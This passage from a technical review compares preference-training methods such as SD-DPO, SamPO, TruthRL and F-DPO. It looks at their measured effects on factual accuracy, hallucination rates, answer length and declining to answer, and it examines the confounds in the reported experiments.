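The comparison with SamPO is also closer than the table suggests. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed SamPO in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* to correct DPO for differences in answer length, which affect the margin because it is a sum over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token in a 60-token reference answer by 0.05, and lowers that of each token in a 135-token answer of the model's own by the same amount. The margin is 3 + 6.75 = 9.75, and more than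 two thirds of it comes from the longer answer. SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one contains and sums over only those, so here both answers would contribute 3.

At their best checkpoints, SD-DPO beat SamPO, a simple length correction, by 1.85 points, which is close to the standard deviation across SD-DPO's three seeds (1.75 points). SamPO was run only once, and its accuracy at the end of training was higher than SD-DPO's average. The evidence that SD-DPO beats SamPO is therefore weaker than the evidence that it beats ordinary DPO on QuALITY.

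If the best result holds up, SD-DPO needs much less data than continued pretraining to reach the same accuracy. Yamamoto and Kawahara estimate that reaching 59.17% by continued pretraining alone would take another 409 million tokens, while SD-DPO used 10.9 million tokens of preference data. They base the estimate on a single point of the published curve for EntiGraph, the earlier method they used to write the synthetic text.

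### Why filtering did not help

Ordinary DPO never gained more than 0.58 points in nine combinations of filter and learning rate, three of them with no filter. Filtering removes the pairs that penalize a correct answer, so this result suggests that those pairs were not the whole problem.

In the run filtered by the document-grounded score, every rejected answer was wrong by the judge's standard, yet accuracy had dropped to 48.84% by the end. Over 98.5% of the model's answers still followed the required format, so the model was picking the wrong options. Penalizing correct answers can't be the main cause of that drop, unless the judge marked a great many correct answers as wrong. The run filtered by the pairwise score lost much less accuracy, but it kept only 11.7% of the pairs, compared with 33.6% in the document-grounded run, and so trained for far fewer steps. Lowering the learning rate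 preserved accuracy about equally well, so much of the apparent benefit of filtering may come from less training.

Style is a natural explanation for the rest. After filtering, the reference answer is still the chosen one in every remaining pair, so training still rewards its style. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes the same problem with pairs that differ clearly in factual precision. More factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so DPO on these pairs made the model's answers much shorter. To fix this, the paper required the two answers in each pair to be within about 10% of each other in length.

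But filtering may also have failed for a reason unrelated to style. It leaves only questions that the model got wrong, perhaps because it never stored the facts. According to Yamamoto and Kawahara, preference training mainly helps a model produce facts it has stored, so training on these questions would probably help least. Inversion puts back the questions that the model got right and trains it to give those correct answers more often, which could raise accuracy even if style played no part. SFT on the model's own correct answers would be a useful control.

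In one test meant to isolate the effect of inversion, Yamamoto and Kawahara removed the inverted pairs from SD-DPO, and the best accuracy fell from 59.17% to 55.82%. However, the run without inversion used the original learning rate, while the full method used half of it. At the original rate, the full method peaked at 56.61% and ended at 50.56%, while the run without inversion ended at 53.30%. A fairer comparison is ordinary DPO on the filtered pairs at half the rate, which peaked at 56.13% and ended at 55.64%. SD-DPO was 3.0 points better at its best and 2.3 points better at the end, based on one seed.

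### The two-feature example with inverted pairs

The two-feature example helps to explain both the advantage of inversion and its main weakness. The pairs with a false own answer still differ by (1, 1) in fact and style, while inversion changes the other half from (0, 1) to (0, -1). Since $p$ is 0.5, the weight is 1, and

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\mu = \begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\-2 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

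Moya and colleagues showed that the first training step depends only on $\mu$, so it changes only the fact weight. The ordinary pairs then have a positive margin, while the inverted pairs are still at 0. DPO gives more weight to pairs with smaller margins, so the inverted pairs now outweigh the ordinary ones and the style weight turns negative. In the linearised solution, the fact weight is 2 and the style weight is -1 (in units of $2/\beta$), which gives every pair the same margin. The result is the same for any $p$, because DPO's weighting always balances the two kinds of pair. With the exact loss, both weights keep growing in magnitude, and their ratio approaches 2 to -1.

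The style preference has therefore reversed, and the model now favours its own style over the reference style. The fact weight is still larger than the style weight, so a true answer in the reference style scores 2 - 1 = 1 higher than a false one in the model's own style. The fact weight is twice as large as with random labels, and four times as large as when the researcher leaves out the pairs with two true answers.

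Inversion has a larger advantage over filtering when each question has its own fact feature. Without inversion, style made up almost all of every margin in this case. With inversion, the updates to the shared style weight largely cancel, so the separate fact weights can grow as quickly as it does.

Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that their proof of cancellation covers only the start of training. They rely on a low learning rate and early stopping to keep the model close to that point. Tie training, which uses random labels, doesn't require the style difference to be the same in every pair, but it leaves some of the bias from the ordinary pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara say a comparison with random labels would be natural, but they haven't run one.

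### Facts that change over time

The largest effects came from AToKE, the benchmark with the question about Brian Kidd's football clubs. Each of its 8,819 cases has an old fact and a new one, and the test questions cover both, with and without a date. The researchers first continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences that stated the facts, then built 387,287 preference pairs. They used the pairwise score for these because there were no long documents to consult. In 85.2% of pairs, the model's own answer was correct and differed from the reference only in style.

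Accuracy was 0.885 before preference training. It fell to 0.738 with ordinary DPO and rose to 0.982 with SD-DPO. The drop with ordinary DPO was mostly on new facts, where accuracy fell from 0.892 to 0.620, while accuracy on old facts fell from 0.878 to 0.855. For both methods, the preference pairs cover the same facts as the test, so these scores measure how well a model recalls facts from its training.

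Yamamoto and Kawahara repeated the experiment with two other models.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers judged wrong | 14.8% | 13.2% | 73.4% |
| Accuracy before preference training | 0.885 | 0.844 | 0.684 |
| After ordinary DPO | 0.738 | 0.485 | 0.673 |
| After SD-DPO | 0.982 | 0.890 | 0.916 |

Ordinary DPO did the most harm to the two models whose own answers were mostly correct, as one would expect if rejecting true answers causes the harm. But the share of correct answers isn't the only factor, because Qwen lost more than twice as much as Llama despite having nearly the same share.

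That explanation is harder to apply to Gemma, because nearly three quarters of its rejected answers were wrong and ordinary DPO still didn't help. By contrast, Yamamoto and Kawahara had found that DPO improved accuracy in PASTA, where the judge accepted fewer than half of the sampled answers before each round of pairing. SD-DPO inverted only about a quarter of Gemma's pairs but raised its accuracy by 0.232, which suggests that balancing the style matters even when most rejected answers are wrong. However, the judge marked 73% of Gemma's own answers in the pairs as wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the same model answering 68% of the test questions correctly. The questions and the grading instructions differed, which may account for some of the gap.

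SD-DPO also introduced new errors. On questions that asked for the new fact and gave the date, Qwen's accuracy fell from 0.901 to 0.870. The model gained 725 correct answers and lost 1,001. It gave the answer to a different case in 71.8% of the losses and the old fact in only 5.0%.

### Longer answers and repetition

After SD-DPO, the models moved towards their own longer style, as the negative style weight in the two-feature example would predict. On QuALITY, answers averaged 28 words before preference training, 200 at SD-DPO's best checkpoint and 382 at the end. This doesn't prove that the style weight caused the increase, since leaving the end token out of the loss may also lengthen answers. SamPO instead shortened the model's answers to only "Answer:" and a letter.

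Some of the longer text is useful. Where the earlier model gave only a letter, the model after SD-DPO usually recalls the story before it chooses. One question asks why a character named Baxter couldn't use his own bathroom. Both before preference training and after ordinary DPO, the model answered in all eight samples that the bathroom was out of order. After SD-DPO, it gave the correct answer in all eight, that he was trying to sneak off the ship. In the published sample, the model describes a locked door and a captain who keeps the key before it answers.

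The test grades only the letter, so it doesn't measure whether such details are true. Yamamoto and Kawahara report that when the model chooses wrongly, it usually generates a coherent but incorrect version of the story with the same confidence. SD-DPO may therefore raise both the share of correct choices and the number of false statements.

If training runs long, the model starts to repeat itself. At the end of the QuALITY run, 14.0% of answers reached the length limit, up from 2.8% at the best checkpoint. Of those that still followed the answer format, 44.5% were correct, compared with 60.0% of normal answers. On AToKE, 18.4% of Llama's answers were longer than 1,000 words. In a sample of 300 of these, 95% of the sentences were repeats, and in one answer the model stated 113 times that a man had played for the Hungarian national team. The judge still accepted 98.8% of the very long answers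 because they contained the expected fact.

On AToKE, GPT-5-mini judged the model's answers both before and after training. Inversion turns each of the model's answers that the judge accepts before training into the chosen answer. If the judge tends to accept a certain kind of false answer, training therefore makes that kind more common, and the final grading counts it as correct. QuALITY avoids this problem because a program can check the answer letter. The AToKE results also come from a single seed, and no person checked the judge's scores.

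General abilities changed little on average, but SD-DPO lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. In all four runs, the three on AToKE and the main one on QuALITY, the score fell 2.0 to 2.6 points from its level after continued pretraining.

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. The closest later work, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya and colleagues, October 2026), tests neither inversion nor factual recall.

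## Measured effects on factual accuracy and hallucination

Most experiments on factual training report accuracy, a hallucination rate or both. At least four changes in a model can improve these numbers, and only one of them is the model learning a new fact.

### Four changes that lower a hallucination score

A model may store a new fact, recall a stored fact more reliably, decline to answer more often, or make fewer claims. The table shows a hypothetical model that is asked 100 questions. At first it adds one false side claim, like the one about the six weeks of "Matsuri", to every answer it gives.

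| | Main answer true | Main answer false | Declined | False side claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Stores 10 more facts | 60 | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| Recalls 10 more stored facts | 60 | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| Declines 20 questions it used to get wrong | 50 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Stops after the main answer in 60 cases | 50 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Training can produce the same scores whether it stores new facts in the model or improves recall of facts the model already had, so researchers can only tell the two apart by examining the model before training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, sampled 256 answers to each training question and counted the question as outside the model's knowledge if none was correct. If some of the samples already contain a fact, training that makes it appear more often has improved recall. The test is imperfect because a model can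 guess the right answer when a question offers only two candidates.

Whether saying less raises measured accuracy depends on how the judge grades answers. A judge that checks only for the expected fact gives the last model in the table 50% both before and after training. A judge that fails an answer for any false claim would accept no answers before training and about 33 afterwards, if the shorter answers are spread evenly, even though the model's main answers haven't changed.

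### What each stage of PASTA contributes

PASTA uses a strict judge. Yamamoto and Kawahara report that the full procedure raised accuracy from 0.02 to 0.82 on questions about 128 news articles. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the questions and reference answers, and graded the results with access to the article. Each score is based on 100 questions, so a score near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, and two separate samples can easily differ by 0.10 by chance.

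The 0.82 comes from the second round of a run with 500 questions per article. With the standard 50, the best score on new questions over seven rounds was 0.68. The researchers had shortened long articles to about 500 characters, so 500 questions is roughly one per character. The test questions were new, but the training questions must have covered nearly every fact in texts that short. None of these tests used an article from outside the training set.

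In the first standard round, accuracy on the training questions was 0.14 after continued pretraining, 0.38 after SFT and 0.67 after DPO. On new questions about the same articles, it was 0.54. The researchers also left out one stage at a time to see what each contributed. The table gives accuracy on new questions.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
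| Without continued pretraining | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Without SFT | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Without DPO | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The model seems to store most of the facts during continued pretraining. Without that step, it never scored above 0.32, even though it trained on 6,400 reference answers per round, first with SFT and then with DPO.

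Removing the preference stage (DPO) also lowered the score by 0.20 to 0.37 in every round, a drop too large and consistent to be sampling error. The size of the effect is less certain. In round 1, the run without DPO and the full run followed the same procedure until the end of SFT, yet they scored 0.25 and 0.38 at that point. The run without DPO also had 200 fewer training steps per round, and Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that they did not equalize computation between the methods.

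In rounds 2 to 7, accuracy on the training questions averaged 0.59 after continued pretraining, fell to 0.42 after SFT, and rose to 0.67 after DPO. SFT lowered accuracy in every one of these rounds, which suggests that most of DPO's apparent gain was a recovery from SFT. The net improvement over continued pretraining was about 0.08.

In one such recovery, from round 5, Yamamoto and Kawahara again asked the model for the three Fujii Kaze songs. After continued pretraining, the model gave the right titles with the right ranks. After SFT, it named the same titles but moved "Matsuri" to first place and added that the song was a big hit on TikTok, with more than 24,000 videos. After DPO, it gave the three titles in one sentence and left out the details it had added after SFT.

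DPO had no such problem to fix in the run that skipped SFT and went straight from continued pretraining to DPO. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 0.18 to 0.26 in the first round, but over the next five rounds it averaged 0.24 before DPO and 0.18 after. This fits Yamamoto and Kawahara's later experiments, in which ordinary DPO directly after continued pretraining usually lowered accuracy. PASTA is therefore good evidence that preference training can stop a model from adding false claims, but much weaker evidence that it improves recall. Grading only the first sentence of each answer would help separate these two effects.

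The procedure also lowered the average score on Japanese MT-Bench++, a test of general conversation, from 4.42 to 4.11 after one round and to 3.81 after seven. Yamamoto and Kawahara consider this loss minimal.

### Reference answers that the model does not know

PASTA gives the model 200 paraphrases of each article before asking it to reproduce answers about it. Much other training starts directly with the reference answers, some of which state facts that the model has never stored. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* cites several studies showing that training on such facts may increase hallucination, among them *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). It concludes that training should use answers the model wrote itself. In preference training on reference answers, the model writes only the rejected answer.

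SFT on reference answers can make a model much less accurate. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the reference answers of CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested it without access to documents. Correct answers fell from 40.1% to 28.9%, and false ones rose from 44.5% to 71.1%. The model declined 15.4% of the questions before training and none afterwards. Wei and colleagues think that training on answers beyond the model's knowledge taught it to produce content it has no basis for. When documents accompanied the questions, SFT raised correct answers slightly, from 48.8% to 50.7%, which supports this explanation.

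The style of the reference answers may explain part of the harm. SFT on CRAG cut accuracy on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, from 83.0% to 16.3%. The drop more likely came from short reference answers teaching the model to answer without writing out its reasoning than from unfamiliar facts about the world. Skipping the reasoning would also hurt accuracy on factual questions that take several steps.

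In *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection*, Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues (2024) had the model write both the chosen and the rejected answer in each pair. GPT-3.5 wrote 5,780 questions about 1,000 Wikipedia articles on ten topics, such as geography, medicine and astronomy. After an SFT stage, the model answered each question with the relevant passage in its prompt, and this became the chosen answer. It then answered ten more times without the passage. The rejected answer was the one of these ten that most contradicted the chosen answer, according to an entailment model.

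They kept only some of the pairs, using two average contradiction scores between 0 and 1:

- The first compares the chosen answer with ten other answers that the model sampled with the passage in view. A score above 0.5 means that the model is inconsistent even when it can read the text, so the researchers dropped the pair.
- The second compares the chosen answer with the ten answers given without the passage. A score below 0.5 suggests that the model already knows the fact, so they dropped these pairs too.

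Suppose the model consistently dates the Moon landing to 1969 when given the passage, but answers 1968, 1970 and 1971 without it. The first score is low and the second is high, so the pair stays.

The test had 200 questions about 100 articles not used in training, on the same ten topics as the training articles. GPT-4 saw the article and chose the more truthful of two answers, one from the model after DPO and one from the same model after SFT only. It made each comparison twice, and the researchers counted conflicting verdicts as ties. All three models, with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, improved on their SFT versions. The filter helped the two smaller models but not the largest. Every DPO run lasted 300 steps, so the filtered runs didn't benefit from shorter training.

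The test articles were new, so the gain can't come from memorizing their facts during DPO. The models may have become better at recalling facts from pretraining, more cautious, or more concise. Judging which answer is more truthful doesn't show which of these changes occurred.

In Yamamoto and Kawahara's later study, by contrast, ordinary DPO on only the questions the model got wrong brought little or no gain. The results may differ because the chosen and rejected answers in the 2024 study came from the same model and so probably differed less in style. Yeo and colleagues also tried chosen answers from GPT-3.5, which had not seen the articles. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, models trained on these answers won more comparisons than the self-trained ones but also lost more.

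### Declining to answer

Researchers can teach a model to recognize when it lacks a fact instead of teaching it the fact. TruthRL does this with reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to a question, and a judge gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct, 0 if the model declines to answer, and -1 if it is false.

If the model would be right with probability $p$, the average reward for guessing is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. Declining gets 0, so guessing is better only when $p$ is above one half. The control run used the same training with only two rewards, 1 for a correct answer and -1 for anything else. Declining then gets the same reward as a false answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing.

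The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG without documents. R-Tuning is an SFT method that replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" when none of the 256 samples was correct.

| Training | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Two rewards | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Three rewards (TruthRL) | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

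TruthRL cut false answers by nearly two thirds, while correct answers fell slightly. The model stopped guessing, mostly on questions it would have got wrong, and did not learn more facts. The control run had both the highest accuracy and the most false answers in the table, so ranking the same models by accuracy and by false answers can give opposite orders.

The effect carried over to three benchmarks not used in training. Across all four, still without documents, correct answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0% and false answers from 53.1% to 20.5%. This is what one would expect if training on separate questions generalizes only through what the questions share, since the model can decline any question but needs a different fact to answer each one.

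When the prompt included retrieved documents, correct answers on CRAG also rose, from 48.8% to 56.6%, while false ones fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. The documents supply facts that the model didn't store, so it probably became more accurate by using the text better. Three judges gave similar results in this setting.

The higher the reward for declining, the more likely an answer must be right for a guess to be worthwhile. With a reward of -0.5, the model should guess when its chance of being right exceeds 25%, and with a reward of 0.5, when it exceeds 75%. The results on CRAG with documents follow this order.

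| Reward for declining | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

A hallucination rate means little without the share of correct answers, because a model can have a very low rate and still be useless. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with a simple rule for checking answers, false answers fell to 3.6%, but correct answers fell to zero because the model declined almost everything. The rule presumably rejected many correct answers, which taught the model not to attempt an answer.

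Wei and colleagues also compared TruthRL with DPO, again on CRAG with documents. In the iterative version of DPO, they rebuilt the preference pairs after every round.

| Training | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 50.5% | 43.7% | 5.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.8% | 40.9% | 5.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 56.1% | 39.8% | 4.1% |
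| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 57.5% | 29.5% | 13.0% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 52.9% | 33.9% | 13.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

DPO on fixed pairs changed almost nothing. Three rounds with new pairs raised correct answers to TruthRL's level, so the remaining difference is in how often the model declines to answer. The fourth round undid about half of that gain, so it matters when training stops.

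Training that always marks the reference answer as chosen has the same weakness as the control run with two rewards, because it treats "I don't know" like any other rejected answer.

### Saying less, or changing the subject

With long answers, researchers usually measure precision, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. A model can reach 100% precision by writing a single safe sentence. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that many studies that optimize precision produce shorter, less detailed answers. Two earlier methods, FactTune (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) and FLAME (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), used automatic fact-checking to build preference pairs for DPO. According to *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, FLAME already had a separate reward for following the user's instructions.

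The 2025 work on reasoning measured precision, detail and quality separately. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ten answers to each of about 4,000 fact-seeking prompts, reasoning step by step before each answer, and the claim checker VeriScore scored every answer. Each DPO pair consisted of the two answers to a prompt that differed most in precision, provided the difference was more than 10 points and the lengths were similar. The model wrote both answers in all 3,700 pairs, so none included a reference answer.

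The method was compared with SFT alone and with online reinforcement learning, which scores the model's new answers throughout training. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
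| SFT on the most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then online training for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then online training for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

SFT raised the model's precision by 10.9 points but reduced the number of supported claims in its answers by a quarter. After DPO, that number was slightly above its original level, so matching the lengths within pairs appears to have prevented the loss on average. The number of supported claims still fell on two of the six sets.

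On the hardest set, Factory, DPO raised the number of supported claims per answer from 7.8 to 16.4, yet GPT-4o preferred the new answers only 30.1% of the time, probably because many of the added claims had little to do with the question. In an early experiment with online training, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and detail but told the user hardly anything about Wildes.

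Online training had a win rate of 54.4%, against 37.8% for DPO, but the online run also rewarded relevance, which the selection of DPO pairs did not consider. Online training for precision alone is a fairer comparison, and it beat DPO by 1.9 points in precision, 4.3 supported claims and 5.7 points in win rate. The win rate was another 10.9 points higher with the relevance reward, so the choice of what to reward mattered more for answer quality in this comparison than the choice of algorithm.

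None of this training supplied new documents, so the added claims were probably facts the model had already stored. Better recall plausibly explains part of the gain, particularly since unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer in the best run while supported ones rose. Training and evaluation both used VeriScore, although with different underlying models. Human checking was too expensive, so no person verified the claims.

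### When one model labels and grades

F-DPO, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, relies even more heavily on a single judge. GPT-4o-mini labeled the training answers as true or false and later graded the trained models using a more lenient prompt. On a sample of answers, its grades had a correlation of 0.8 with human grades. This supports the grades in general but doesn't rule out errors that the training and the evaluation share.

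The pairs don't compare a reference answer with the trained model's own. They come from Skywork, an existing collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, plus artificial ones in which a language model rewrote a correct answer to include two or three errors. After the label swaps, the researchers had 45,000 pairs:

- 20,000 with a true chosen answer and a false rejected one
- 15,000 with two true answers
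- 10,000 with two false answers

For the first group, the loss replaces $m$ with $m-\lambda$, which requires an extra margin of $\lambda$. The other pairs use the ordinary DPO loss. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 100, a margin that training is unlikely to reach, since the odds between the two answers would have to change by a factor of $e^{100}$. In practice, this strengthens the push on these pairs and keeps it from fading. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the push starts at twice its value in ordinary DPO, and at a margin of 20 it is about eight times the ordinary value. The push is already close to its maximum when $\lambda$ is 100, which explains why the researchers saw little further benefit from higher values.

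The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. The test prompts in the first three results columns come from the same source as the training data. AlpacaEval is a separate set of 805 general prompts.

| Model | Before | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
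| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

On the first set of prompts, ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse, and F-DPO beat it on all seven. Gemma-2-2B did worse after F-DPO than before training, although the paper describes F-DPO's improvements as consistent. Three runs with different random seeds on Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results, so the advantage over DPO isn't due to chance in a single run.

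For most models, the required margin lowered the rate more than the label swaps did. For Qwen3-8B, swapping labels alone lowered DPO's rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, the margin alone lowered it to 15.0%, and both together lowered it to 8.4%. Gemma-2-9B was an exception. Its best result, 6.4%, came from ordinary DPO on swapped labels.

Qwen3-8B, which improved the most on the first set of prompts, got slightly worse on AlpacaEval. Before training, its hallucination rate was 42.4% on the first set and 1.7% on AlpacaEval with the same judge, a difference that a lack of knowledge wouldn't easily explain. Some prompts in the first set weren't factual questions, including one that asked for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini gave the DPO model's compliant answer a factuality score of 1 because it promoted illegal actions, and gave the F-DPO model's refusal a 9. Part of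 the measured drop in hallucination therefore comes from the model refusing more harmful requests.

TruthfulQA is a check that doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini. Its multiple-choice form measures which of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can't gain by declining to answer or stopping early. It could still gain by favouring cautious wording, if the true options are more cautious. The researchers ran the test only on Qwen2.5-14B, with 500 questions.

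| Training | Correct choice | BLEU of free answers against true reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 0.106 |
| SFT | 37.1% | 0.142 |
| DPO | 47.2% | 0.105 |
| F-DPO | 58.5% | 0.099 |

F-DPO raised the share of correct choices by 8.5 points, the paper's best evidence that the model became better at telling true statements from false ones. The SFT model's free answers were closest in wording to the true reference answers, but it was the worst at choosing the true answer.
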